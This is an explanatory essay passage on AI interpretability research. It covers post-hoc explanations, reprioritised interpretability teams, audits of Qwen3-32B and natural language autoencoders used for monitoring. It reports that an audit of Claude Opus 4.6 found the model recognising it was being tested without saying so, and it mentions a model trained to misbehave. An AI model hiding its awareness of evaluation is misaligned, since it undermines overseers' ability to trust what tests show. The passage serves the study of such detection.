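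Post-hoc explanations can still help find faults. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which reflects the equipment rather than the patient's health, and grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. One accurate clue can be enough to reveal a fault, but showing that a model has no serious faults takes a far more complete account of how it works.

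No readable model can match a large language model's range of abilities, so some researchers have tried to understand the network itself. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. A full explanation has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

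In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The audits suggest that roughly 90% of the neuron signals examined have one main function. Mowshowitz considers this progress important but thinks some reactions to it were overexcited. Knowing what most of the parts do doesn't make the whole model understandable. People struggled to use a price formula with eight visible coefficients, and Qwen3-32B has over a million neurons.

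Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes a snapshot of the network's activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The score improves as the rebuilt snapshot gets closer to the original.

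Reconstruction quality gives the researchers a check that doesn't depend on whether people like the text, because a fluent description that omits most of the information should produce a poor reconstruction. But the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness or readability, so the two models could in principle use words in ways that allow good reconstruction but mislead a human reader.

The researchers therefore also tested whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a model that had been trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than those with other tools. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised it was being tested but hadn't said so, and other methods supported this finding.

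Lindsey thinks this kind of translation is tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, if a translation says that a model suspects it is being tested, an auditor can treat that as a lead to check by other means.
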